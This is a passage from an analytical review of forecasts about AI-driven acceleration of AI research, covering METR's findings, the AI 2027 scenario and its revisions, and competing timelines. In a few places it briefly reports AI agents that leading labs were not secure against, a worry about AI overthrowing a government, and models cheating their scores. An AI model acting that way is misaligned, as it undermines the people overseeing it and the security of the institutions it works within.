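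Patel's argument probably does not require agents to be good at this. If enough of AI research has a clear score, a company could let people choose the problems and still go much faster. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the work has such a score. One critic in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that turning vague goals into scores that models cannot cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a video game it has never played. How well a model predicts unseen text has guided pretraining for years, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of judgement, honesty or good taste in research.

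### How an acceleration could fade

A real acceleration could also stop before it became an explosion. In a note on the economists' paper, METR lists several possible causes: shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments, and improvements that apply only to certain algorithms or only to research skills. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

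AI might be excellent at refining current algorithms but poor at finding new ones. Progress would then speed up until the refinements ran out. Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expecting models to be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, and this to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". The counterargument is that easier experiments also help people find new methods. The faster progress in Anthropic's index since October 2025 doesn't show whether the gains come from new methods or from refining old ones, because both raise the index.

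AI might get much better at AI research but not at much else. Salvaggio points out that much recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which mainly strengthens skills such as coding and mathematics. Patel replies that learning methods usually turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple coding problems, and both spread to many other tasks. GPT-6 is still narrow in some ways, since it cannot do Patel's video editing, yet it is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. If an intelligence explosion compressed that much progress into one year, the resulting AI's uneven abilities might not matter much. The historical record supports Patel, though gains in other fields have been smaller and slower than those in coding.

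Data could become the limiting factor later. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how people who expect an explosion think it would happen. After automating research, AI would generate its own data and practice environments within a few months, and then develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. If the generated data is poor, the process would stall before AI develops that method.

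Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this by combining training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had suggested that such a result would make an intelligence explosion look less likely. Patel interprets it differently because the data improved mainly through better filtering and text generation. Machine learning researchers do that work, so AI systems that can replace them could do it too. This argument seems right for pretraining, but less so for fields like medicine.

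A shortage of compute could also arrive with little warning. Suppose experiments use 40% of a company's chips, demand for experiments grows tenfold a year, and the number of chips grows 3.3-fold. After about ten months, experiments would need every chip, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Until then, researchers might report no shortage. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year is therefore good evidence about 2027, but much weaker evidence about an acceleration that multiplies research labour a hundredfold.

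### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from the products companies build with it and from people's adoption of those products. Adoption is usually slow. Electric power became available in the 1880s, but factories gained little from it for about forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think slow adoption limits how quickly AI's abilities improve, because some skills come only from experience in the world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, could not learn everything they needed in simulation.

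*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that rapid progress in models would not bring a rapid takeoff of the whole economy, because removing people from every physical and digital process would take a long time, even with much better robots.

The best reply is that a software-driven explosion requires adoption only by an AI company, which can use its own models within days, without a regulator's permission or a rebuilt factory. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in half a year, far less than forty years. Christiano's worry about AI that could overthrow a government doesn't depend on widespread use either.

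Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited the claim. In late 2025, they published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect rapid change. Both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong" AGI, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree about how soon that could happen. METR's assessment covers one company's models, so it has little bearing on the argument about the economy. In the interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slow adoption is one possible answer, and another is that customers' work contains few of the well-specified tasks on which models have improved most.

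### Research, capabilities and the economy

Much of the dispute mixes up three claims: that AI research is speeding up, that AI capabilities are improving faster, and that economic growth will accelerate. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the views of people who expect superintelligence in nearly the same way and notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed. Someone can therefore accept a claim's direction but doubt its speed.

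AI research could speed up without capabilities improving faster if the extra effort only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Even if capabilities did improve faster, economic growth might not speed up if companies and governments took years to reorganise. There is now strong evidence that research has sped up, at least in coding and running experiments, and good but less certain evidence that capabilities are improving faster on tasks with checkable answers. There is no comparable evidence of faster growth in the world economy, where the growth rate would have to rise about sixfold to meet Christiano's test for even a slow takeoff.

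Naam mainly disputes how much capabilities would rise if research sped up, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute how quickly capabilities change the economy. An explosion inside an AI company could prove Naam wrong while the economy still looked normal for a year or two. Smith doubts that the explosion is the right question, since AI is already improving very quickly. When he published Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. The speed of takeoff still matters for anyone who has to prepare, because people can do much more with ten years of warning than with ten months.

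### What would count against each side

Jane Street, a trading firm, hosted a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), it planned to revisit the dispute in October 2026 with a new panel that included Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed it in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

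Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI with a fixed pool of compute will set off an explosion within three years, such as ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, whereas Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil does expect large gains by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If those predictions come true, that would not count against Kokotajlo's view, because he expects much more.

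Another test is how fast OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research grows from Naam's figure of 12 minutes. By the end of 2027, it would pass four hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's benchmark horizon recently has, but would reach about one hour if it doubled every seven months.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Counts against |
|---|---|
| AI does all the research at a leading company | Erdil's 2040 median |
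| Progress keeps speeding up while growth in staff and chips does not | Naam's weak loop |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks passes four hours | Naam's view that benchmark gains mostly fail to reach real work |
| Models improve at open-ended research as fast as at coding | Lambert's and Salvaggio's limits |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon is still about an hour or less | Patel's and Kokotajlo's timelines |
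| Progress returns to its old pace despite more staff and chips | A strengthening loop |
| AI does nearly all the research, but progress is still only about twice as fast as before | An explosion soon after automation |

The last observation would be especially informative, because most of the fast side's predictions depend on automation leading to much faster progress. Delays in automation would matter less, since Kokotajlo allows that it may come in 2028 or 2029. Christiano made his estimate assuming that the companies don't slow down, so if they or governments held back development, the lack of an explosion would be weak evidence about who was right.

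Economic growth is a poor test over this period, because ordinary growth in 2027 would be consistent both with no intelligence explosion and with one that had not yet affected the wider economy. Growth anywhere near 19%, however, would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology.

Even the final outcome would be weak evidence about who had judged the odds better. If Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion within three years at 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, then three years without one would favour Erdil by a ratio of only 1.6 (80% to 50%). An explosion in that time would favour Kokotajlo by a ratio of 2.5 (50% to 20%).

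## AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) places the intelligence explosion in 2027. It was published in April 2025, when the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Few forecasts are specific enough to check this closely, and 20 months have now passed since publication.

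The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but their median estimates were later. For example, someone who gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 18% and 2029 12% has a most likely year of 2027 but a median of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, reports that Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 before publication and that others on the team expected an explosion later. It suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

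### Four milestones and their multipliers

In AI 2027, the explosion begins with the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading company can, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when it will arrive partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend, and the scenario places it in March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) then gives each milestone a multiplier for how much faster algorithms would improve than with human researchers alone.

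| Milestone | What it can do | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All programming for AI research | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best people | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best people | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every kind of intellectual work, far better than the best people | 2,000 |

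AI 2027 dated the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would take to get from each one to the next, then dividing by the multiplier. A step that would take people five years takes one year at a multiplier of 5, or about six months if the multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 25 along the way. Assuming no growth in training compute, the median estimate for the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year, with wide error margins.

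The multiplier is not the same as overall acceleration, because it leaves out progress from larger training runs. If algorithms provide two thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing as before, a multiplier of 5 gives an overall acceleration of

2/3 × 5 + 1/3 ≈ 3.7.

### What has happened so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to 75% in July, and by August the AI Futures Project, the group they work for, put it at 70–90%. The average covers some very different results:

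| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI takes over much of coding in early 2026 | Broadly right |
| Best Chinese models are six months behind | About seven months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this |
| Leading company is secure against insiders and criminal groups | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own AI agents |

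The revenue comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The scenario's most important prediction for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up research, and assessments of that prediction have varied widely. In the February grading, which the blog Second Thoughts discusses, the boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

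AI did become more useful in those nine months, but the evidence behind the two figures also differs. The early figure relied on the team's own estimates of uplift, including a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The later figure relies on one company's capability index and METR's guess about causes. It is too early to call the scenario far too fast or too slow on this point.

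With the same two-thirds share for algorithms, an overall acceleration of 1.7 means that algorithms are improving about twice as fast. That doubling, not the 1.7, is comparable to the superhuman coder's fivefold speedup, which the scenario requires by March 2027.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation about three years later than the old calculations had. The model tracks "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach the "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

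| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

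AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to progress in coding agents. New models had kept to the faster time-horizon trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

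In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to date the automated coder, one from company revenue and one from coding uplift, the speedup AI gives to software engineers. The simplest uplift calculation assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

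5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Changing one value at a time moves the date by up to a year:

| Assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2, near the top of METR's trial results | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
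| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is hard to estimate because surveys of Anthropic's staff used different samples and averages. The uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 was the median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the uplift of 4 in April was a geometric mean from a later survey.

The time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. The August version required a training run before software improvements could take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

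### The November revision

The team then changed its dates more in response to METR's assessment than to any earlier evidence. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

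| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps rising at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each index point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

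The last method is the most fragile. It keeps only the rare simulations that match METR's estimate, so it treats an uncertain measurement as exact. Suppose METR would get such a high figure half the time if it were true, and a tenth of the time if the real acceleration were lower. A starting probability of 4% that the figure is true would then rise to about 17%, whereas the method treats it as 100%. The team instead suspects that something in its model was wrong, but has not yet established what. Requiring simulations to also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May gives a later date than February.

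Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) thinks that people have updated too quickly. Tadepalli doubts the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, and shows that even a sevenfold speedup would have an odd implication. Under Redwood Research's formula, Anthropic would then be better off losing 91% of its experiment compute than losing its frontier models.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. The full effect of AI should be larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The survey also covers a different company. Still, researchers are less likely to answer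 carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, not the later step to AI that matches experts in every field. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tests how much that step could matter by separating two kinds of research judgement: predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, and judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast at judging real value, the forecast moves back 20 months, to February 2029. Nobody has measured how much slower that improvement would be.

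In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to that by the end of 2028.

### Greenblatt's miss

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's assessment implies a speedup of about 70%, which is between two and five times what Greenblatt expected.

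The likely source of the error is labour uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive. In Redwood's formula, that gives an overall acceleration of

2/3 × 1.7^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23,

near the middle of Greenblatt's range. An overall acceleration of 1.7 would take a labour uplift of about 3.7. So Greenblatt was wrong by roughly a factor of two about how much AI helps researchers, if METR is right and experiment compute grew as usual.

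Greenblatt had already found that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that time horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected them to be four times as long. But he thought horizons on typical internal work at AI companies were only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, so the extra ability would speed up research only where companies could turn the work into easily checked tasks.

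Greenblatt's forecast may also have missed by less than it appears. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and attributing 80% of that gain to AI gives 1.24, which is within his range. If he was forecasting the average over 2026 rather than the level in November, a low figure early in the year would also narrow the gap. The miss is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but it isn't enough to treat 1.7 as settled.

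### What panels of forecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration (METR, 2025). The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

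The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 rate in the first year, it would need to run at four times the 2018–2024 rate in the second.

METR also asked for the same probability if AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about whether AI would reach that ability. Assuming that AI would do well on day-long tasks changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected this by 2027.

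They disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. These medians are imprecise because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

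Later results suggest that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. Todd compares events with forecasts from the LEAP panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who predict AI progress. Most expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

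But the forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is a reason to distrust forecasts of late arrival for capabilities that AI companies can test and train for. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, since none of these questions was about whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration.

### Extrapolating horizons, automation and acceleration

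Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They assume that METR's time horizon will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024, rather than every seven months, as it did earlier. The table extrapolates at both rates from two starting points to a target of three working months, or about 500 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
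|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success on METR's tasks (November 2026) | October 2027 | About the end of 2028 |
| 12 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's research tasks (September 2026) | Mid-2029 | 2033 |

Mid-2028 looks slightly late based on the first row but early based on the second, which uses Naam's figure for real research. The choice of tasks and the required success rate therefore matter at least as much as the doubling time.

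Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, or five percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 70% around May 2027 and 90% around September, which roughly fits Todd's dates.

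An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points passes 90% in January 2027. Two points are not enough to determine which curve is right, and the early rise came partly from where the rating scale sets its cut-off. The last few tasks may also take much longer than either curve implies. Even at 100%, people would still give instructions and supervise, so the share that Claude leads could reach its maximum before AI fully automates research.

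Cotra argues that superintelligence could arrive within a year of November 2026 if the acceleration compounds. The starting point is METR's twofold pace, and the assumption is that each gain in capability speeds up researchers enough to make the next gain come sooner. A simple version makes the result easier to examine. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and that its pace doubles again after every k years' worth of progress at the old rate. Ten years' worth then takes

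k / (2 ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−10/k)) years.

| Progress needed to double the pace (k) | Time for ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 year's worth | 0.7 years |
| 2 years' worth | 1.4 years |
| 4 years' worth | 2.4 years |
| The pace never doubles again | 5 years |

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's index rose about as much as it used to rise in two years. This implies that k is about 2 if the pace doubled gradually over the year, or about 1 if nearly all the acceleration came after April. Cotra's date lies between the dates for these two cases, but the calculation also assumes that k stays constant and that ten years' worth of progress is enough for superintelligence. If research runs short of compute or easy ideas, k rises and the date becomes years later.

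### Dates for different events

These forecasts are often grouped together as predictions of "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement", but they refer to different events. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic forecast another event, a model training its own successor from start to finish. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he expected to see an example within a year or two, at least for a model weaker than the best available.

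| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A model trains its successor | By about May 2028 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% for 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation of AI research | 2040 (median) |
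| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| ronbodkin | Top-expert-dominating AI | February 2029 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | By November 2027, if acceleration compounds |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Probably not in 2027 |

The spread partly comes from different definitions of the milestone, since Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research well before it could replace every researcher. But definitions account for little of the roughly 13-year gap between Erdil's date and the one from Lifland's team, because both are forecasting nearly the same event.
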